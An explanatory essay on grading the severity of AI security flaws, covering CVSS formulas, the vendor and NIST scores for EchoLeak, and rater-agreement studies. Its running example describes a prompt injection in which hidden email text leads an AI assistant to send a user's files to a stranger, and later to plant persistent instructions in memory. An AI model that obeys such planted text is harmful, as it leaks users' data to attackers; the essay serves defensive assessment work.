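# Fixed Rubrics and Expert Judgment in Grading the Severity of AI Security Incidents

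## What is graded, and the two ways of grading it

Organisations that build or run software grade the security problems they learn of, usually as Low, Medium, High or Critical, to decide what to repair first and whom to warn. They now do the same for AI systems. Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that reads a user's email and can open the user's files. An outside researcher reports that an email with hidden text can make the assistant send those files to a stranger when the user asks for an inbox summary. The attack worked in 6 of 20 tries on a test account. The company's security team has to grade the report today.

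The team is grading a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event in which harm or near harm occurred, and as far as the team knows, nobody has lost a file. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms and near harms, makes about the same distinction. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors normally to leave out proof-of-concept security demonstrations that led to no harm and no credible near harm outside the test. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. An attack on a real customer would count if a clerk happened to stop the transfer in time, but usually not if the assistant's own filter blocked it. A flaw and an incident that results from it can also deserve quite different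 grades. For example, a flaw may expose every file a company holds, but the one time somebody uses it, the only loss may be one person's shopping list.

Severity is how bad the effects of a vulnerability or incident are or could be, regardless of how likely anyone is to exploit it. Risk combines severity with likelihood in a particular setting, and priority is a problem's place in the queue for repair or response. The best-known severity grade is the 0-to-10 score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US standards agency NIST states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier critics who say that companies often use it as one anyway. Severity and risk can differ widely. A vendor's basic CVSS score describes a reasonable worst case and assumes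 that attackers have a working exploit, but only three to five percent of publicly listed vulnerabilities have known exploits, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from FIRST, which maintains the system. FIRST expects customers to adjust the score for threats and local conditions before using it to set priorities.

For the leaking assistant, severity is arguably high because the files could contain anything. The risk is close to zero for a customer who never connected a file store, but considerable for a law firm that did. Priority depends on severity, risk and what else is waiting to be dealt with. That queue has grown a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's announcement that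 April of a model able to find and exploit flaws on its own.

### Who issues the grades

The vendor is often the first to grade a flaw. The CVE Program gives known software vulnerabilities public identifiers, called CVEs, and authorises organisations called CNAs, many of which make the flawed products, to issue the records and attach scores to them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose remit fits best, frequently the vendor, the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public, that CNA has 72 hours before the decision passes to a body above it. A record must include an affected product, a cause, a description and a public reference, but it does not have to include a severity score.

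AI companies have begun to take on this role. Anthropic was appointed on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give such companies a role in issuing records for flaws that their models discover. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its content rules) and hallucinations from its policy, and generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its own servers. It is unclear how the server exclusion fits with the CVE Program's rule that a CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE based only on the type of technology, including cloud and AI, though the rules leave room for judgment. Under a policy like OpenAI's, the company in the example could fix the leak on its servers, and the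 only severity grade would be internal.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, republishes CVE records and for years aimed to add its own score to each. In April, NIST (2026) stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that their CNA had already scored. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025. According to SC Media's summary, NIST now reserves full treatment for flaws that appear in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), affect federal government software or affect software classed as critical. Some records may have no score at all, because MITRE, which issues records as a last resort when no vendor CNA exists, describes scoring another party's product as resource-intensive.

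This removes a second opinion. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/16/2026* (2026) compares the answers of GitHub, the code-hosting company, with NIST's own. For one vulnerability, CVE-2026-44454, the two agreed on seven of eight questions but disagreed on availability, meaning whether the system stays up. GitHub answered that the flaw had no effect on it, while NIST answered High because the record listed nothing to limit the effect. If only the vendor's answers were published, a reader would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

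Staff who run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also grade the severity of those flaws, and their grades determine the payment. At the software company GitLab, the security engineer on rotation calculates a CVSS score that determines both the severity and the size of the bounty, according to the company's *HackerOne Process* handbook page.

Incident databases grade severity after the event, if they grade it at all. AIID editors fill in fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but there is no field for severity. Atherton and McGregor set only a threshold for entry, which is that the harm must go beyond ordinary friction. A corrected court filing and a serious injury can both meet it. A researcher who wants to rank those incidents by severity has to supply a harm scale.

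### Why AI agents strain the usual questions

The assistant in the example is an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Its behaviour varies between runs, so the same email may leak the files on one attempt and do nothing on the next. CVSS rates an attack's complexity as low or high, and an attack that works 30% of the time doesn't clearly fit either rating. That success rate is little obstacle to an attacker who can send ten thousand emails. Microsoft (2023) covers a related class of attack, in which someone alters valid inputs to make a model err. It counts a vulnerability only where the alteration "consistently leads to incorrect outputs", and it is hard to say whether six successes in twenty attempts would qualify.

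The attack also arrives as ordinary text. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. GCVE's *CWE 1427* entry, a copy of the standard catalogue's description of the weakness, attributes it to applications that pass trusted and untrusted instructions to the model without differentiating them. This makes questions written for conventional software harder to answer. Under CVSS, raters must decide whether a person other than the attacker has to take part in the compromise. The user did ask for a summary, but that is the product's normal use, so two sensible raters could answer differently. The question of privileges is also unclear, because the attacker needs no account to send an email, yet the assistant acts with all the user's permissions.

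The damage depends on what the model can reach. The hidden text might produce only an odd summary if the model has no access to files, but it might produce a transfer if the model has access to a payment system. Microsoft's severity table for AI systems accounts for this by basing the grade for prompt injection on the resulting security impact, so the same technique can receive different grades in different products. This seems right, but the rater must know how each customer has connected the model to other systems, and vendors often do not know.

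### From fixed rubric to holistic judgment

A fixed rubric has set questions, set answers and a set rule for combining the answers. The core of CVSS version 3.1, for example, has eight questions with two to four permitted answers each, and a formula that turns the answers into a number. A string called the vector records the answers, so anyone can see which ones two raters disagreed on. In holistic judgment, an expert grades the case as a whole, without a rule for combining its features. The *Severity* page of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, offers both methods on one form. The reporter can pick a level from None to Critical by judgment, or fill in a CVSS calculator.

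Much practice falls between these two methods. A decision tree such as SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) fixes the questions and how the answers lead to a result, but the result is an action instead of a score. Microsoft treats its AI severity table as guidelines and also weighs ease of exploitation, which brings some likelihood back into the severity grade. Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, programs start from a rating such as CVSS and then consider "bumps" where the score differs from the actual business impact. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, leaves more to judgment. It publishes baseline ratings for common flaws but lets the program owner choose the final level.

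Grading with a fixed rubric still requires judgment. Someone has to decide whether a user who asks for a summary is taking part in the attack before the formula can be applied. Even earlier, a CNA has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability at all, and the CVE Program expects CNAs to use discretion in that decision. An expert who has graded two hundred prompt injections probably follows something like a rubric too, but nobody else can inspect it.

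### Three tests of a grading method

Whether a rubric or an expert does better depends on what one wants from the grade. The main criteria are whether raters agree, whether an interested party can influence the grade, and whether the grade puts the right problems first.

The stated aim of CVSS is that different people should give the same vulnerability the same score. Wunder and colleagues quote its specification as intending scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization". This also means that one person should give the same score each time. Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people to grade the same vulnerabilities again after nine months, and about two thirds changed a severity rating.

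A vendor grading its own product would rather publish a Medium than a Critical, while a researcher whose bounty rises with severity wants a higher grade. Under a rubric, either one can shift the grade only by changing an answer, which others can see, though the rubric also shows everyone which answer to change. An expert's grade can shift without leaving a visible record like this.

Putting the right problems first is the hardest of the three to check, because doing so requires knowing which flaws attackers went on to use and what damage followed. A severity grade also may not contain all the information needed to set priorities. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), bases the urgency of repairs in federal agencies on four variables: exposure of the asset, known exploitation, whether an attacker can automate the exploit,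 and technical impact. Only technical impact is close to severity as defined here.

A method can pass the agreement test and fail this one. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of four conditions: the attack works over the internet, needs no login, needs no action by the user, and stops the service. Five raters apply it to two flaws. The leaking assistant gets 2 points, because the user has to ask for a summary and the service keeps running. A bug that lets anyone crash a settings page, which restarts by itself in ten seconds, gets 4. All five raters agree on every answer, but they send the team to fix the settings page while the files leak, because the rubric has no question about what data could get out. Experts can also agree on a wrong grade, for instance if they all trained at a firm that didn't take chatbots seriously.

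### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, how far independent raters give the same case the same grade, is the percentage of cases on which they match. It flatters them, because two people handing out four labels at random will match now and then. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Here are two invented raters and ten cases.

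| Case | Rater A | Rater B | Gap in bands | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Low | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Medium | High | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | High | High | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | High | High | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | High | Critical | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Critical | Critical | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Critical | Critical | 0 | 0 |

The two raters agree on seven of the ten cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Rater A labels two of the ten cases Low and rater B labels one, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The same product is 0.09 for Medium, 0.09 for High and 0.06 for Critical, for a total of 0.26. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 0.59.

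Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so Low against Medium costs as much as Low against Critical. The quadratic weighted form squares the gap between the two grades, which makes a gap of three bands nine times as costly as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

In the table the squared gaps sum to 3 over ten cases, an average of 0.3. The chance figure is the average squared gap over all hundred pairings of one of A's ten grades with one of B's, which is 2.1. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.86. If B's grades on cases 2 and 8 were swapped, so that B called case 2 Critical and case 8 Medium, the raters would still match on seven cases and each would still use every label as often as before, so plain kappa would stay at 0.59. But the squared gaps would sum to 11, and weighted kappa would fall to about 0.48.

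Weighted kappa suits severity bands because they are ordered, but a high value can hide a real problem. In the original table, B's grade is one band higher than A's in every disagreement. If the team repairs everything graded High or above this week, case 5 gets repaired under B's grade but waits under A's, and the weighted kappa of 0.86 does not show this.

Both forms also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose two raters grade the same ten cases, and each calls nine High and one Medium, but they pick different cases for the Medium. They agree on 80% of the cases, but the agreement expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. A low kappa on a batch of very similar vulnerabilities may therefore reflect the batch more than the raters, and comparing kappas from two studies is risky unless both report how the grades were distributed.

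## How CVSS turns a rater's answers into a score

Bug bounty programs, vendors and OWASP's scoring system for AI agents (AIVSS) all use CVSS scores as a starting point, so the way CVSS turns a rater's answers into a score affects their grades too. FIRST released version 3.1 in 2019 and version 4.0 in November 2023. Version 3.1 remains in use, and NIST was still comparing its own 3.1 answers with GitHub's in July 2026.

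### The eight questions

Version 3.1 asks eight questions, which FIRST calls base metrics. Every answer except the one about scope stands for a number.

| Question | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
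| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if scope is Changed, Low 0.68 and High 0.50) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; the answer selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
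| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can take the system down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

FIRST's version 3.1 specification narrows the rater's choices. The rater has to assume that the attacker knows the system well and that the product is configured in whatever way the attack requires. The rater counts only what the attacker gains from the flaw, so if someone could already read the files and can now change them too, the flaw harms integrity but not confidentiality. Confidentiality can be rated High without a total leak, since the theft of an administrator's password is serious enough.

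Scope is Changed if a flaw in one component can damage something under a different security authority. A security authority is whatever controls who may use which resources, such as an operating system or an application with its own accounts. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it checks permissions itself.

### The formulas

The three impact weights go into an impact sub-score (ISS):

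ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. One High gives 0.56, while three give about 0.915. The scope answer then determines how the ISS becomes an impact figure:

- Scope Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

The term with the fifteenth power is close to zero for most flaws and reaches about 0.6 when all three impacts are High. The four remaining answers give the exploitability figure:

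Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise it is Impact + Exploitability when scope is Unchanged, or 1.08 times that sum when scope is Changed, with a maximum of 10 in either case. CVSS then rounds the result up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. Small errors in computer arithmetic can make the rounded score too high. In JavaScript, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which a naive program would round up to 0.4, so FIRST supplies a procedure that rounds using whole numbers.

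A score of 0 is rated None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. There are 2,592 possible combinations of answers but only 101 possible scores, so many quite different flaws have the same score. This is one reason FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

### EchoLeak, scored twice

EchoLeak is the nickname of CVE-2025-32711, a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Microsoft describes it as an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, so it closely resembles the leaking email assistant. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE even though the product runs only as a hosted service. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws in hosted-only products.

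GCVE (2025) reproduces the NVD record, which holds two scores. The 9.3 has Microsoft's security team as its source, and the 7.5 has NIST's NVD staff. Both raters judged that the attack works over the network with low complexity, and that it needs no privileges and no action by a user. They also agreed on High for confidentiality and None for availability. They differed on two answers:

- Microsoft: scope Changed (S:C) and integrity Low (I:L)
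- NIST: scope Unchanged (S:U) and integrity None (I:N)

Neither of these feeds into exploitability, so that figure is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

With Microsoft's answers the rest goes as follows:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.721 − 0.004 = 4.717
- Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3, Critical

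With NIST's answers it is shorter:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, High

The next table starts from Microsoft's vector and changes one answer at a time, except in the last row, which has both of NIST's changes.

| Change to Microsoft's vector | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
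| No change | 4.717 | 3.887 | 9.293 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Scope Unchanged | 4.217 | 3.887 | 8.104 | 8.2 | High |
| Integrity None | 3.993 | 3.887 | 8.510 | 8.6 | High |
| User Interaction Required | 4.717 | 2.835 | 8.157 | 8.2 | High |
| Attack Complexity High | 4.717 | 2.221 | 7.494 | 7.5 | High |
| Scope Unchanged and Integrity None | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.482 | 7.5 | High |

Any one of these changes is enough to lower the rating from Critical to High. NIST and Microsoft agreed that the attack's complexity was low. If they had disagreed only about that, the gap would have been the same 1.8 points.

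The record includes no reasons for either set of answers, but one can make a case for each. Copilot reads documents and mail that other services also use, so the rule about a database that serves a single application doesn't apply, which favours Changed. But the same Microsoft 365 permissions arguably govern both the assistant and the documents, which favours Unchanged. NIST's integrity rating of None fits the published description better, since Microsoft mentions only disclosure. Perhaps Microsoft counted the attacker's influence over the assistant's behaviour as a limited modification.

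Microsoft also answered three optional questions, called temporal metrics in version 3.1, about the state of the threat. It reported no known exploit code (weight 0.91), an official fix (0.95) and a confirmed flaw (1). Multiplying the base score by these weights gives 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. With these answers included, EchoLeak's severity was High when it became public. The record still shows 9.3 and Critical because those describe the base score alone.

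A customer can change the score further with environmental metrics, which adjust it to local conditions. Suppose a law firm takes NIST's vector and rates its confidentiality requirement as high. This multiplies the confidentiality weight by 1.5, to 0.84, and the score becomes 6.42 × 0.84 + 3.887 = 9.28, or 9.3. A company that keeps nothing sensitive in the service would multiply by 0.5 instead and get 5.7. The gap between these two scores is twice the gap between Microsoft's and NIST's.

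### The quarrel over the formula

In December 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticized CVSS in a white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *Time to Change the CVSS?* They objected in part to people reading base scores as risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The blogger tmart234 (2022), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, says the white paper also objected that CVSS ignores context and whether lives or property are at stake, and that it produces inconsistent or clumped scores.

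The more basic objection is that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification and does arithmetic on ranked categories. The answers to each question have an order, but their definitions don't establish how far apart they are. Low damage to confidentiality is worse than None and better than High, but the definitions give no reason to weight Low at 0.22 and High at 0.56. Similarly, the weight for Attack Vector drops by 0.07 from Adjacent to Local and by 0.35 from Local to Physical, and nothing in the definitions implies that ratio.

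The numbers CVSS assigns to the answers can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. For example, one flaw might work only from the machine itself and leak everything (AV:L, C:H), while another works over the internet and causes Low damage to both confidentiality and integrity (AV:N, C:L, I:L). If both get the answers that make an attack easiest on complexity, privileges and user interaction, with scope Unchanged and no other damage, the local flaw scores 6.2 and the internet flaw scores 6.5. If Low were worth 0.15 instead of 0.22, it would still fall between None and High, but the internet flaw would score 5.7 and rank below the local one.

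FIRST explains roughly where the numbers came from. Members of the special interest group that maintains CVSS described real vulnerabilities as vectors and sorted them into severity groups by judgment. Consultants from Deloitte then adjusted the parameters until the formula reproduced those groups as closely as it could. The special interest group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination its members considered High might score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, add that the members used five severity levels while the scale had only four bands above zero, which left the consultants to decide where the two middle levels went. They also note that FIRST gives no explicit rationale for the constants or the fifteenth power and has not published enough data for anyone to repeat the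 exercise.

On this account the formula is a curve fitted to expert opinion, which somewhat weakens the objection about ranked categories. The weights needn't measure anything as long as the scores come out in the order that experts would choose. Mell, Spring (one of the critics) and colleagues tested whether they do. They took the 66 vectors that account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD and had twelve experts from the CVSS group compare them in pairs, on a five-point scale from much less severe to much more severe. The researchers merged the twelve orderings with a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores that followed the merged ordering completely while staying as close as possible to the official scores.

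The official scores were off by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, a good fit that is within FIRST's allowance of half a point. An error of 0.40 would still move a 9.3 below the Critical line. The experts belonged to the group whose opinion the formula was meant to capture. They compared sets of answers rather than actual flaws, so they could not have noticed anything the questions leave out. The result supports treating the formula as a faithful summary of what its maintainers think, but it doesn't show whether they are right about which flaws do the most damage.

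FIRST's main reply to its critics concerns how the scores are used. Its user guide, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), states that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. A participant in the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) had already made the same point more bluntly, calling reliance on the score alone "a vulnerability management 101 problem". This is a fair answer to some of the criticism. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, for example, complains that CVSS scores do not correlate with exploitation in the wild, but a measure of severity need not predict what attackers will choose. However, the reply doesn't address the formula. If the weights are arbitrary, the score is a questionable measure of severity too.

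### What version 4.0 changed

In version 4.0, FIRST dropped the formula and changed the questions, of which there are now eleven. The Scope question is gone. The rater instead answers the three impact questions twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent system, meaning anything outside the vulnerable system that is harmed. The answers record both sets of impacts, whereas a rater who answered Changed for Scope under version 3.1 had to score only the component that was worse affected.

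The old complexity question is now two questions. Attack Complexity covers only the defences an attacker has to get around. A new question, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise when the system runs normally, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if it happens to hit the right moment. User Interaction now has a middle answer, Passive, for cases where the victim does something ordinary, such as opening a web page an attacker has altered.

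With the customer's optional answers included, version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations, far too many for volunteers to rank. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification, sorts them into 270 sets of supposedly comparable severity. It does so by grouping related questions and giving each group a few levels:

- attack vector, privileges and user interaction: three levels
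- complexity and attack requirements: two
- damage to the vulnerable system, together with how much the customer needs that system protected: five
- damage to subsequent systems: three
- maturity of known exploits: three

Multiplying these gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. A vendor who answers only the base questions can reach 36 of them, because the others depend on threat information or on the customer.

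Experts then compared vectors representing the sets, and FIRST treated each comparison as a chess game won by the vector the expert judged more severe. The Elo system, which ranks chess players from their results, turned the wins and losses into points. The difference in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated one more severe. FIRST doesn't give the exact relation, but under the usual chess settings, experts would judge a set with a 100-point lead more severe about 64% of the time. Someone has to choose the settings for the Elo method. FIRST reports that the choices tended to converge, and considers the resulting order stable.

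To turn this order into scores while keeping the old bands, FIRST asked the group's more than 30 members to mark where Low should end and Medium begin, and likewise for the higher bands. Five replied, and FIRST averaged their marks. Within each band, a clustering procedure then gave the same score to sets with similar points. The line between High and Critical in version 4.0 is therefore based on the average opinion of five people. They presumably knew the subject well, and the method may be sensible, but it relies on holistic judgment, made once, with the results stored in a table.

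The last step adjusts the scores of vectors within a set. The most severe vector gets the set's full score, and the others score slightly lower for each step below it. In a made-up example, a set scores 8.0, and the next sets down in two of the groups score 6.8 and 7.4. A vector halfway down its set in the first group loses half of the 1.2-point gap, or 0.6. The same vector is at the top in the second group, so it loses nothing there. The average of the two reductions is 0.3, so the vector scores 7.7.

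Spring and colleagues' objection about ranked categories mostly no longer applies, because the table starts from judgments about order, which is all that ranked categories provide. Part of the problem remains in the final stage of the calculation, which treats every step down within a group as equally large. The scores also have a better empirical basis than a set of unexplained constants, though it consists of opinions about severity rather than records of damage. The group drew up the 270 sets by rule before the experts compared anything, so the comparisons could not have shown whether two vectors in the same set differ a lot.

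CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has gone further and rebuilt CVSS version 4.0 as decision tables that convert a rater's answers into a severity band without a numerical score. The tables don't rank vulnerabilities within a band, but this may matter little if experts disagree about that ranking anyway.

### What the questions miss in an AI agent

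A better scoring table can't account for features that no question records. The wording of version 3.1 also leaves unclear whether the leaking assistant's 30% success rate means low or high attack complexity. Low complexity means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success", while high complexity means that success takes measurable effort and depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. On a vector like Microsoft's, choosing one rating over the other changes the score by 1.8 points.

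Version 4.0 is clearer here, because FIRST excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity and mentions repeated attempts under Attack Requirements. A rater could reasonably answer Low for the first and Present for the second. But Present applies whether an attack works 1% or 40% of the time, and it doesn't show whether that rate will change when the vendor updates the model.

User interaction has also become easier to rate, since asking for an inbox summary is close to FIRST's examples of Passive. If the assistant asked for permission before sending a file and the user agreed, the answer would be Active, so the rubric gives credit for a confirmation step. The credit is the same whether users read the question or habitually click through it.

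Version 4.0 still has the boundary problem behind the EchoLeak dispute, under a different name. It counts two systems as one if either exists only to serve the other, and an agent's tools rarely fit that description neatly. Raters could therefore disagree about whether the user's files are part of the vulnerable system or a subsequent system. One might record the loss under the vulnerable system, another under the subsequent system and a third under both, and the lookup table treats these three answers differently.

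Some AI failures hardly fit the impact questions. Suppose a medical chatbot has a flaw that lets an outsider make it give dangerous advice, while no data leaks, no stored record changes and the service keeps running. A strict rater answers None to all three, and because the impact is then zero, version 3.1 returns 0.0 however easy the attack is. But FIRST also defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a rater relying on that wording could answer Low or High. For an attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user, with scope Unchanged, those answers give 5.3 and 7.5. The severity rating therefore ranges from None to High, depending on whether the rater counts false advice as altered data.

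Version 4.0 lets a customer raise the grade if an attack could predictably cause a major injury or worse. Neither version covers financial loss or the number of customers affected, which may be the main things a security team wants to know when an agent has access to a payment system. The rater can record an unauthorised transfer as damage to the integrity of the bank's system, but the vector would be the same for a transfer of ten dollars and one of ten million if the rater judged both serious.

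Persistence is hard to record too. If the hidden text also plants an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, later conversations may leak files even after the user has deleted the email. A rater can count this as a change to stored data, but the vector has no way to separate an instruction that keeps working from a typo in a saved note. Version 4.0 has optional supplemental questions about whether attackers can automate an attack, how easily a service recovers, and whether one success gives the attacker a little or a lot. These come closer to what matters for an agent, but by design the answers don't affect the score.

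## How often CVSS raters disagree

The CVSS formula always gives the same score for the same answers, so two raters who score a flaw differently must have answered at least one question differently. Wunder and colleagues have published the most detailed study of how often this happens. Before the main survey, they asked three experienced raters, and then 18 more, which questions people argue about at work. Attack vector, user interaction and scope came up often. Complexity, privileges and impact also caused trouble, but mostly because short descriptions leave out facts that raters need.

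Wunder and colleagues built the main survey around the first three questions and chose common flaws they expected raters to disagree on. Their results therefore describe common but difficult cases, and raters may well disagree less often across all flaws.

### What 196 raters answered

All 196 participants were using CVSS at the time. They had an average of 6.5 years of experience with it, and about half rated themselves as advanced or expert. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, and each group scored four vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. The researchers based the correct answers on FIRST's official example scores for the same or similar vulnerabilities.

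The first group, of 97 people, scored a database flaw and two cross-site scripting flaws, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The reflected kind works only if the victim clicks a prepared link, while in the stored kind the code is saved on the page and runs for anyone who visits. The second group, of 99, scored flaws in Google Chrome and Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF can trigger, and a flaw in some banking apps that lets an attacker pose as the bank's server. The fourth problem in each group was a minor weakness, discussed below.

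| Flaw | Question | Official answer | Raters' answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Banking apps | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Reflected scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% Required | 0.25 |
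| Stored scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| All except the banking apps | Scope | Changed for the two scripting flaws, Unchanged for the other three | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed for each flaw | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answers would produce. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones. For stored scripting, counting None as 0 and Required as 1 gives a variance of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. Random answers would give 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.244 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.02.

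The coefficient of 0.75 for the banking apps makes agreement look much better than it is. It treats the four Attack Vector answers as equally spaced, so Network and Adjacent are one step apart and Network and Local are two. In the CVSS formula, those gaps are much closer in size, at 0.23 and 0.30. A simpler measure is how often two randomly chosen raters would give the same answer, which is 52% of the time when raters split 60–40.

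The Scope answers look like guesses. Raters split about 60–40 in favour of Unchanged on all five flaws, whichever answer was correct, so most were wrong about both scripting flaws, where the correct answer was Changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Microsoft and NIST also disagreed on Scope, and on one other question, when they scored EchoLeak.

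These splits don't necessarily change the severity band. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 with its official answers and 7.8 with Local instead of Network, and both scores are High. The stored scripting flaw scores 5.4 with the NVD's vector, and changing user interaction, scope or both gives scores from 4.6 to 6.4, all Medium. To move a flaw like this into another band, raters usually have to differ on something else too, such as privileges or impact.

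The two minor weaknesses were a web server that reveals its version number and the lack of a browser setting that makes scripting attacks harder. Neither does any damage by itself, so under FIRST's rules the severity should be None. Only 9.2% of raters gave that grade to the first and 7.1% to the second. One participant admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector just to get a Low score, using the rubric to record a judgment already made about the case as a whole.

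### The same raters nine months later

Wunder and colleagues invited 115 of the participants to a second survey nine months later, and 59 replied. Each rescored two problems from the first survey, mixed with two new ones. The researchers had picked the less consistently rated scripting flaw, the less consistently rated PDF flaw, and both minor weaknesses.

| Problem | Raters | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
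|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Revealed version number | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing browser setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

In the study, 68% of participants changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Ratings went up about as often as down, so the raters hadn't simply become stricter over the year.

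The instability also seems to be spread across raters rather than confined to a careless minority. About 68% of raters changed at least one rating, as expected if every rater had the same chance of changing a given rating, independently for each problem.

### What predicts errors

In the first survey, raters with more years of CVSS experience did no better than others, and neither did those who said they knew the documentation well. The best predictor was a rater's score on seven test questions about the documentation. Raters who said they consult the documentation while scoring also did better. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance. This is some evidence that the problem comes more from CVSS's questions than from the raters, though unmeasured traits could also matter.

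Most participants knew that CVSS scoring was inconsistent but still found it useful. Wunder and colleagues state in their introduction that 85% found CVSS inconsistent and 80% found it useful. Their detailed results differ somewhat. According to the university's summary, FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, which follows the detailed results, almost half agreed that CVSS has too much inconsistency, an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, and three quarters called it useful. The 85% probably refers to the statement that scores depend on the rater, which someone can accept without thinking the problem is serious.

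### Other studies, and what they count as correct

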